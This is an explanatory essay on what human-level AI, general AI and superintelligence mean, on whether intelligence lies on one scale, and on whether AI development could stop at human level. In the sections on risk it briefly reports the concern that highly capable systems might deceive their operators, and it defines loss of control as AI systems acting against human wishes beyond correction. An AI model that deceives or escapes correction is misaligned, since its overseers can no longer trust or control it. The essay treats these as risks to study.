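# Human-level AI, superintelligence and the danger of systems below human level

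## What do "human-level", "superintelligent" and "general" mean?

A human-level AI does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. A superintelligence would be far better than people at virtually all such tasks and, on stricter definitions, better than large groups of experts working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations within the next decade.

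Any plan to have human-level AI without superintelligence raises two questions. Can people build or ban one without the other? And could a system below human level, such as a narrow or animal-like one, still cause a catastrophe? A ban on superintelligence alone protects people only if developers can stop short of it and the systems they are still allowed to build are tolerably safe. If a program that can only design viruses could help kill millions, the ban draws the line in the wrong place, even if everyone obeys it. If serious danger does require superintelligence, the risk depends almost entirely on how easily a human-level system could become superintelligent.

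Human-level AI and superintelligence can be "separable" in at least three senses, and a person can accept one while denying another. They are separable by definition if the two terms refer to different systems. They are separable in time if there would be a useful gap, of months or years, between their arrivals. They are separable by choice if people could build human-level AI and then not build superintelligence. Systems that differ by definition could still arrive in the same week, and even a long gap doesn't guarantee a choice, because rival developers may keep working toward superintelligence during it.

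Proposals that rely on choice also disagree about where to stop. *Four Phases of AGI*, an online essay on AI strategy, divides progress into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent phases. It treats these as blurry bands of still unknown width that society can stretch or shorten. It proposes building and using powerful human-level systems while staying below "g(doom)", its term for the level of general ability at which humanity would have little hope against a system with the wrong goals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes stopping earlier, by preventing both human-level general systems and superintelligence and building competent but narrow and controllable tools instead.

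### Where the definitions put the line

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good only at chess, and Bostrom thought that even there it was not vastly better than the best players. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and they are worse than a single person at many things, such as real-time conversation. He allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which are close to the narrow systems of the second question, but set them aside. He distinguished superintelligence from human-level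 AI but thought the step between them might take days rather than years.

Bostrom's definition doesn't distinguish levels below superintelligence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", does. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and its meaning depends heavily on who is using the term. The paper classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The examples below are from the paper, as of 2023.

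| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none yet |
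| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers, image generators | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess engine Stockfish | none yet ("artificial superintelligence") |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better on some. Physical tasks do not count. To qualify as general, a system must also have what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, above all the ability to learn new skills.

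The grid shows how widely definitions of "AGI" vary. Some researchers argued in 2023 that chatbots already were AGI, a usage that Morris and colleagues place at Level 1. Most of the older academic definitions fall at Level 2. Morris and colleagues judge that OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, best fits Level 4. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an even more demanding definition, under which an AI is AGI once it beats the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. That definition makes AGI nearly the same as superintelligence, which makes it hard to ask whether people might build one without the other.

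Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Level 2. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. This is a higher bar than Level 5 of the grid, which compares systems with individuals. As an illustration, they describe a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify the date because experts with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. A system at expert level in everything, but no better, falls between AGI and superintelligence, and they have no name for that range.

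Definitions of "human-level" also differ in which humans they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the skill in question, so a system rated Competent at translating from Finnish has to match the median person who can translate from Finnish, rather than the median person, who cannot. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and compare a system with that sample in ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They reserve their middle profile for a system that beats the sample's median in all ten. This is stricter than "most tasks" in one respect, because a system that is brilliant otherwise but learns poorly would fail it and might still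 pass on the grid.

### One number for intelligence

Genewein and colleagues can afford to be loose about exact thresholds because they lean on an older and more abstract measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to measure the intelligence of any agent whatever, be it a person, a dog, a fly or a program, without using people as the yardstick. They start from an informal idea: intelligence is the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that reflects how well things are going. Chess is an environment in this sense, with a reward for winning, and so is guessing coin tosses for money. The agent's score is the total reward it can expect in each environment, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

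$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

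This account treats intelligence as a continuum because it gives every agent a single real number. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. A program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations scores higher. Remembering one step further back raises the score again, and also planning two rewards ahead raises it further. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the maximum score. The formula has no step at the human level, since it doesn't refer to people. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would fall, and they wonder whether the human brain would score very well against some learning algorithms, since so much of it serves the human senses.

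"Human-level" and "superintelligent" are therefore two points on a continuum, which people choose for their own purposes. Genewein and colleagues accept this and require only that the points be far apart. The two terms are still distinct by definition, much as warm and scalding water are. But the definitions alone give no reason to expect progress to pause at human level. We also can't infer from the continuum how fast progress would pass that level, or whether anyone could halt it there.

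Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Its weights are set by the length of programs run on an idealised computer, the reference machine, and choosing a different machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which leaves the weights without a justification. More important for questions of danger, Legg and Hutter point out that an agent can have a very low score and still be superb at a few specific, complex tasks, so a low score is not evidence that an agent is harmless.

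### Generality comes in degrees

The grid divides systems into narrow and general, with nothing between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that forecasts of a system's impact need to account for the degree. They propose six levels. A G.0 system can do nothing in any domain. A G.1 system has mastered a single task, such as one game, but can't transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several domains that call on different abilities, G.4 the majority of human cognitive domains and G.5 all of them. They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at G.3.

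The objection applies to the table more than to the idea behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range. But the lack of a category between narrow and general matters. A system that could read the biological literature, design experiments and run laboratory robots, but do little else, would be neither a chess engine nor a general intelligence, and a rule about "narrow AI" would have to classify it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column to the table for complex tasks across several domains.

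### Three systems on the grid

Stockfish plays chess better than any human, so it is Level 5 and narrow, and G.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. It is probably as close as any system comes to one of Bostrom's domain-specific superintelligences. But such a machine gets a very low Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess carries little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. The table-keeping program scores higher. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need human engineers to adapt it.

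AlphaFold belongs in the same cell as Stockfish. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. It is as narrow as Stockfish, but its task concerns the physical world, and the grid doesn't record that difference.

A current general-purpose model is much harder to place. Genewein and colleagues report that by late 2026 AI systems had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. On tasks like these the models belong at Level 4 or 5. Genewein and colleagues also find them weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning,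 and conclude that they are "superhuman in many respects" but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Taken literally, that conclusion places them at Level 1 in the general column, alongside the 2023 ChatGPT. One could argue equally well for Level 2 or higher, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system must pass or what share of them, and they leave open whether every level requires the ability to learn new skills. Because the models' abilities are so uneven, a single level leaves out most of what someone assessing them would want to know.

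### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale; the researcher Kaj Sotala sets the threshold at ten million deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but an engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic without being existential, because humanity would survive and keep control of its future. Loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, may be either kind of risk, depending on how far it spreads and whether people ever recover from it.

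The distinction matters because a system might be able to cause a catastrophe but have no prospect of ending or permanently subduing humanity. Morris and colleagues expect concerns about existential risk to arise mostly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels of general AI, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. For narrow systems of every level, and for general ones below Expert, they expect the risk to come more from what people do with them. That claim is about who causes the harm and doesn't limit how many people could die. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter, since a system that became strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. They rate autonomy, the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps without human direction, on a separate scale that runs from tool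 to independent agent. They do so because two systems in the same cell of the grid can carry very different risks if one waits for instructions and the other does not.

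## Is there one scale of intelligence with a human level on it?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single intelligence score, but nobody can compute it. Most arguments about AI rely on a cruder scale, with animals at one end, people somewhere along it and machines on course to pass them. If such a scale describes intelligence well, "human level" is a point on it, and developers could in principle notice a system approaching that point and stop there. Otherwise, a system could be far ahead of people in some respects and far behind in others for years, and no one could say exactly when it reached human level.

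### From the mouse to Einstein

The best-known version of the line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two drawings. One shows intelligence as people encounter it in everyday life, running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The other starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, and continues far to the right of both. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both in its design. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

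If distance along the line in the drawing measures how much work it takes to build a mind, AI should take a long time to get from mouse to chimpanzee and almost no time to get from the dullest person to the cleverest. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with dates in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. In that case, nobody could stop at human-level AI, because that stage would last only about a day.

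Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, called the argument "superficially plausible" in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Her data on game-playing programs point the other way. Chess is the clearest case because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

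$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points is worth about 0.91 per game. Beginners rate around 800 and the highest rating that any person had reached by 2020 was 2882, so the human range covers more than five such leads. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace dates the first complete chess program to 1957 and puts its rating at about 800. Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating, and she counts the crossing as complete only in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. That makes 49 years. She could find no transparent sources for the early ratings, so the figure is rough, but no plausible error would turn half a century into a day.

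Other games look similar. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, AI took about 25 years to cross most of the human range in Go and about 40 years to go from good amateur to world-class in checkers. The paper also warns that most of its examples are board games. The human range seems wide outside games as well. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

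Grace argues that people with nearly identical brains perform so differently because every generation acquires new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only slowly, so people differ in how much damage they carry. Breaking random parts of a machine will produce many worse machines, but we can learn very little from their variety about how hard the original was to design or how to improve it. If she is right, the similarity of human brains is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, and the wide spread in human performance is poor evidence against it, since we should expect a spread whether or not the forecast is right.

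Alexander, who had once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, considers another explanation, that brains aren't built for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one from Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using the brain in much the same way and playing nearly as badly as anyone can. This would explain why Grace found that programs took roughly zero years to get from no chess at all to beginner level. Chess also has no mouse level, so it can't be used to compare the width of the human range with the width of the range below it. Alexander doubted this explanation because of driving, which relies on the vision and movement that brains did evolve for. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him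 to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander ends up leaning towards Hofstadter's view. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the scale would then lie inside the human range, and AI would take a long time to cross it. The nearest real measure he can find is the encephalisation quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. A chimpanzee scores five times as high as a mouse, and a person only three times as high as a chimpanzee, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is bigger. But if we subtract instead of dividing, the gaps are 2 and 5, and the one between chimpanzee and person is bigger. Alexander doesn't know which calculation to use, and the quotient gives no basis for choosing.

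I think the main problem with placing minds on a line, even if intelligence has only one dimension, is that the distances between them depend on the unit. Ranking a mouse, a chimpanzee and a person is easy, but the forecast needs those distances. Engineering effort would be the right unit for forecasting AI, but nobody has measured it, and it needn't match brain anatomy, test scores or years of evolution.

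A position on the line also doesn't translate directly into power. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave people enormous power. Davis replies that a much larger earlier increase, in our animal ancestors, had no such effect. To the suggestion that a supercomputer will be to people as people are to mice, he responds, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

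The speed at which AI crosses the human range has also varied greatly between subjects. The chatbots of late 2022 often got school arithmetic wrong, and within four years AI systems were answering questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. That is far slower than Alexander's overnight scenario and far faster than the crossing in chess. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, though he points out that this took less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. Part of the delay may be specific to language models, which reach the human range quickly by learning from text that people wrote but need other methods to get beyond it.

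### Minds with many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a blue whale. He argues that there is no evidence for any such order, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own continuum. For example, a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns (Kelly gives no source for this), and a calculator excels at arithmetic. He compares the single scale to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with people on the top rung, although every living species has had just as long to evolve. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

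That conclusion is too strong. Suppose we describe each mind by a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking. If one mind scores higher than another on every item, we can meaningfully call it smarter, however we weight the items. If each mind scores higher on some items, which one is smarter can depend on the weights. Kelly's many dimensions are therefore only a small problem for the idea of superintelligence, which by definition is better than people at virtually everything. They are a much bigger problem for "human level", because whether a system matches people overall, when it doesn't match them on every item, depends on the weights we choose.

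Kelly also argues against superintelligence on the grounds that engineers always face trade-offs and no single machine will beat people at everything. But a machine may not need to beat people at everything to be dangerous. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* points out that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in specific ways, but that this stopped mattering once people could reshape the world and chimpanzees survived only because people let them. Sotala goes further, arguing that superiority in one crucial capability might be enough for a catastrophe.

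The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that if somebody listed every type of task, gave each a weight, tested a system on all of them and combined the results into an overall intelligence of 3.56, somebody else could always build an equally plausible model that gave a very different number. They also ask why people should be the standard at all. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and people can't detect electric fields in water or recite a hundred digits of pi unprepared.

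Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that one number might summarise people's intelligence reasonably well, because in people the skills that IQ tests measure may go along with many others. That may not hold for AI, so when a language model scores above the human average on an IQ test, as several have, we can't assume that it has the other skills too. By the same reasoning, a mistake that no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes would look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't make them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations we see in people.

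### The bee and the beaver

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the standard example of the idea that people have general intelligence and animals do not. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person who watches them can learn to do both. Bostrom and Yudkowsky liken the AI of their day, such as Deep Blue, to every living thing except *Homo sapiens*, because each is competent in one restricted domain. They call human intelligence "significantly more generally applicable" than that of other animals, but leave open whether it is truly general.

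The example confuses what an animal does by instinct with what it can learn, particularly by watching. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tested what bees can learn by watching. They built a puzzle box with sugar water inside. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstration, two for 36 hours spread over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days. No bee opened a box, though one bee once pushed a blue tab all the way.

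Even training a bee to open the box was hard. Bees readily pushed the red tab but ignored the blue one, so the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab and gradually took it away, which took about two days per bee. They then paired trained bees with untrained ones for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step and had spent at most 13.3 hours with the boxes, far less than the colonies that failed.

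The sample of fifteen bees is small, and only two of the five that learned went on to open ten or more boxes by themselves. All five had watched a bee that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five observers whose partner made two separate pushes learned anything, so the result may depend on how the trick looks. Still, bumblebees learned by watching something that no bee in the control colonies worked out alone, an ability that many researchers had thought unique to people. The task was still a way of getting sugar, which bees already do, and a human had to design it and start the process with long training. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how much bees and people differ, but wrong to call people the "sole exception" to the rule, because other animals also depart from it to some degree.

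It also matters whether we compare individuals or groups. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people differently sized versions of the same puzzle, in which they had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow slits in a divided space. The ants, which mistook the load for food, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Some human groups could talk. Others wore masks and sunglasses and weren't allowed to speak or gesture, so they had to coordinate mainly through the load, as ants do.

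Groups of ants did better on the puzzle than single ants, partly because a group kept moving in one direction for longer and so repeated fewer mistakes. Groups of people who could talk did about as well as their average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, and silent groups did worse than individuals. In some cases the ants beat the groups of people. But a single person still found the puzzle easier than a large group of ants did, as one of the researchers told Nautilus for *The Collective Power of Ants*. So people rank above ants as individuals but can rank below them in groups, at least on this one task, where ants have had millions of years of practice at carrying things home. This makes it harder to place AI on a single scale of intelligence, since developers can run one copy of a model or ten thousand.

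The most famous claim that an animal outdoes people at a mental task concerns a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) scattered five numerals across a touch screen for a fraction of a second, then covered them with white squares. Ayumu and a group of university students had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

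Ayumu had practised for a long time, though, and the students hadn't. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, trained people on the same task, and their accuracy at 210 milliseconds rose to about Ayumu's level. Ayumu's result is therefore no longer evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. But he still roughly matched practised people on a demanding memory test, which is odd if chimpanzees sit well to the left of the village idiot in every respect. Unequal practice also affects comparisons between people and AI, where the machine has usually had far more practice than the people.

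### Measuring generality apart from capability

Bees, ants and chimpanzees differ from people in how hard a problem they can solve and in how many kinds they can tackle. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) proposes a way to measure the two separately. Because no agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, the paper treats an agent as fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. An agent that fails at some easy tasks but succeeds at some hard ones is less general.

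To apply this, one plots the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty $h$. Call that curve $\psi(h)$. The agent's capability $C$ is the area under the curve. Its spread $S$ measures how gradually the curve falls, and its generality $G$ is the inverse of the spread:

$$C = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - C^2} \qquad G = \frac{1}{S}$$

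Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task below 5 and none above. Another solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it solves every task in half of the subjects and none in the rest. Both have a capability of 5. The first agent's success rate falls from 100% to 0% at a single difficulty, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. The second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. A third agent that solves every task below difficulty 1 and none above has low capability but is as general as the first. On this metric a simple animal can be general at a low level, which doesn't fit the usual contrast between narrow machines and general people.

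Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures of capability and generality to people, other animals and AI systems, using several cognitive and perceptual tests. They found some highly capable agents that were very specialised, and some general agents that were not highly capable. Their generality metric can be calculated for a single agent, whereas the *g* factor, psychologists' usual measure of general intelligence, rests on correlations between test scores across a population. It is unclear what population a new AI system would belong to.

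Whether an agent looks general depends on how one defines difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a computer, while recognising a friend's face in a crowd was for decades easy for people and hard for computers. If difficulty means the share of people who fail at a task, people will look general and a computer will look patchy. Defining it by the number of computing steps a task takes could reverse that result. The choice of tasks matters too, since an agent can be general only over the tasks included.

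### If people are not general either

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and concludes that people fall well short of this. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random order. The scrambled signal would contain all the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Existing programs already do things that unaided people can't, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. As a general test for tasks that no person can learn, Yampolskiy suggests estimating whether learning the task at human processing speed would take more than 120 years.

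Yampolskiy argues that AGI can learn everything learnable, including everything that any superintelligence could do, so AGI and superintelligence are the same, and human-level AI is less capable. He concludes that this settles the long dispute over how fast AI would get from AGI to superintelligence, because the transition happens at once, "from definitions".

The claim about people seems right, and hardly anyone in this debate denies it, but the conclusion about speed doesn't follow. Suppose one machine matches a typical person at most cognitive tasks and another can learn anything. Yampolskiy would call the first human-level AI and the second AGI, and he says himself that an AGI restricted to human domains and human ability would just be human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues would call the first AGI, and the second would presumably count as a superintelligence. The time between the two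 machines is the same whichever terms we use.

The definition also implicitly requires AGI to learn quickly. A machine that could learn anything, but took as long over each subject as a student does, would be general in Yampolskiy's sense, but for many years it wouldn't be better than people at much. He excludes this case by requiring that AGI learn *efficiently*, and that requirement is much of the reason AGI is superhuman under his definition.

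Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that generality comes in degrees, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree. On this view, people are quite general but not as general as possible, and human-level AI differs from superintelligence. If generality is instead all or nothing, people aren't general and "AGI" means superintelligence. The choice matters in practice because a treaty against AGI would permit human-level AI under Yampolskiy's definition but forbid it under the one Genewein and colleagues use.

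Yampolskiy argues that if somebody had combined all the narrow AI systems of 2020 into one agent, it would have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems. By that measure, AI passed human level before ChatGPT existed, which shows how much the choice of weights can affect where human level falls.

### How uneven AI is

The AI systems of late 2026 are hard to place on a line from the village idiot to Einstein. They have settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but Genewein and colleagues find them weak at continual learning and robust planning.

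Earlier models had uneven abilities too. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could beat the median candidate in about 20 of the advanced exams that American high-school students take. But it lost at tic-tac-toe, even when told to play its best, and didn't recognise that it had lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages, but *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes asking it for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401.

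Researchers still want a single number for progress, and there are at least two candidates. One is an index that combines many benchmarks. It rises in roughly a straight line, which suggests steady progress. The other is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It grows exponentially, which suggests an explosion. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different vertical scales, and that neither really measures AI capability. This is the same problem Alexander had with the mouse and the chimpanzee, although the data are now much better.

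Unevenness also changes what it would mean to stop at human level. If a system counts as human-level only when it matches people in every faculty, which is close to the standard Burnell and colleagues set for their middle profile, it qualifies when its weakest faculty catches up. By then, its other faculties may be far beyond any person's. The more uneven the system, the less time there is between human level in this sense and superintelligence, and there might be none. If the standard is an average across faculties, the system qualifies earlier, but the date depends on the weights, and people who disagree about the weights could disagree about the date by years.

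The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, thinks AI may never go through a humanlike stage. Today's chatbots would need to get better at some things and considerably worse at others to resemble a normal person. She warns that people who wait for an AI that acts just like a human before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard.

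## Could AI development stop at human level?

The best-known reason to doubt that developers could stop AI near human level comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would probably build it in the twentieth century.

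Good's argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than people, so it doesn't cover the step that matters most here, from human level to somewhat beyond it. Good (1962) had guessed at that step in an earlier essay. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the baby Newton and better. This guess is much like Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein and has the same weakness, since nobody has measured the distances between these levels of intelligence.

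### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which part of it fails. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as the average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He has three premises:

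1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers therefore argues that AI won't stop by itself, which leaves open the possibility that people will choose to stop.

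Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Both arguments fail if the brain depends on something no machine can reproduce, and the second also fails if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers thinks these possibilities unlikely, but in 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

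The second premise rules out a natural stop at human level. It depends on whether the method that first produces AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make the babies more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate simulation would still be of a human brain. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

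AI development could still stop at human level if there is no easy way to improve on human intelligence, or if people happen to be able to build minds only up to their own level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. Stockfish's programmers can't beat it at chess, so the idea that nobody can build something cleverer than themselves is already false in narrow domains, though it has some intuitive appeal.

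To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 73rd generation is a thousand times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

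The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the Turing case is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, so the Turing example gives little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, though the thesis may still be true.

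Chalmers also argues that the process of AI systems building more capable successors doesn't have to start at human level. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. A system far below human level overall could therefore start the process in principle. A rule that permits everything short of human-level AI would permit such a system, for example one that was excellent at AI research and poor at most other things.

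### What a factor of ten billion buys

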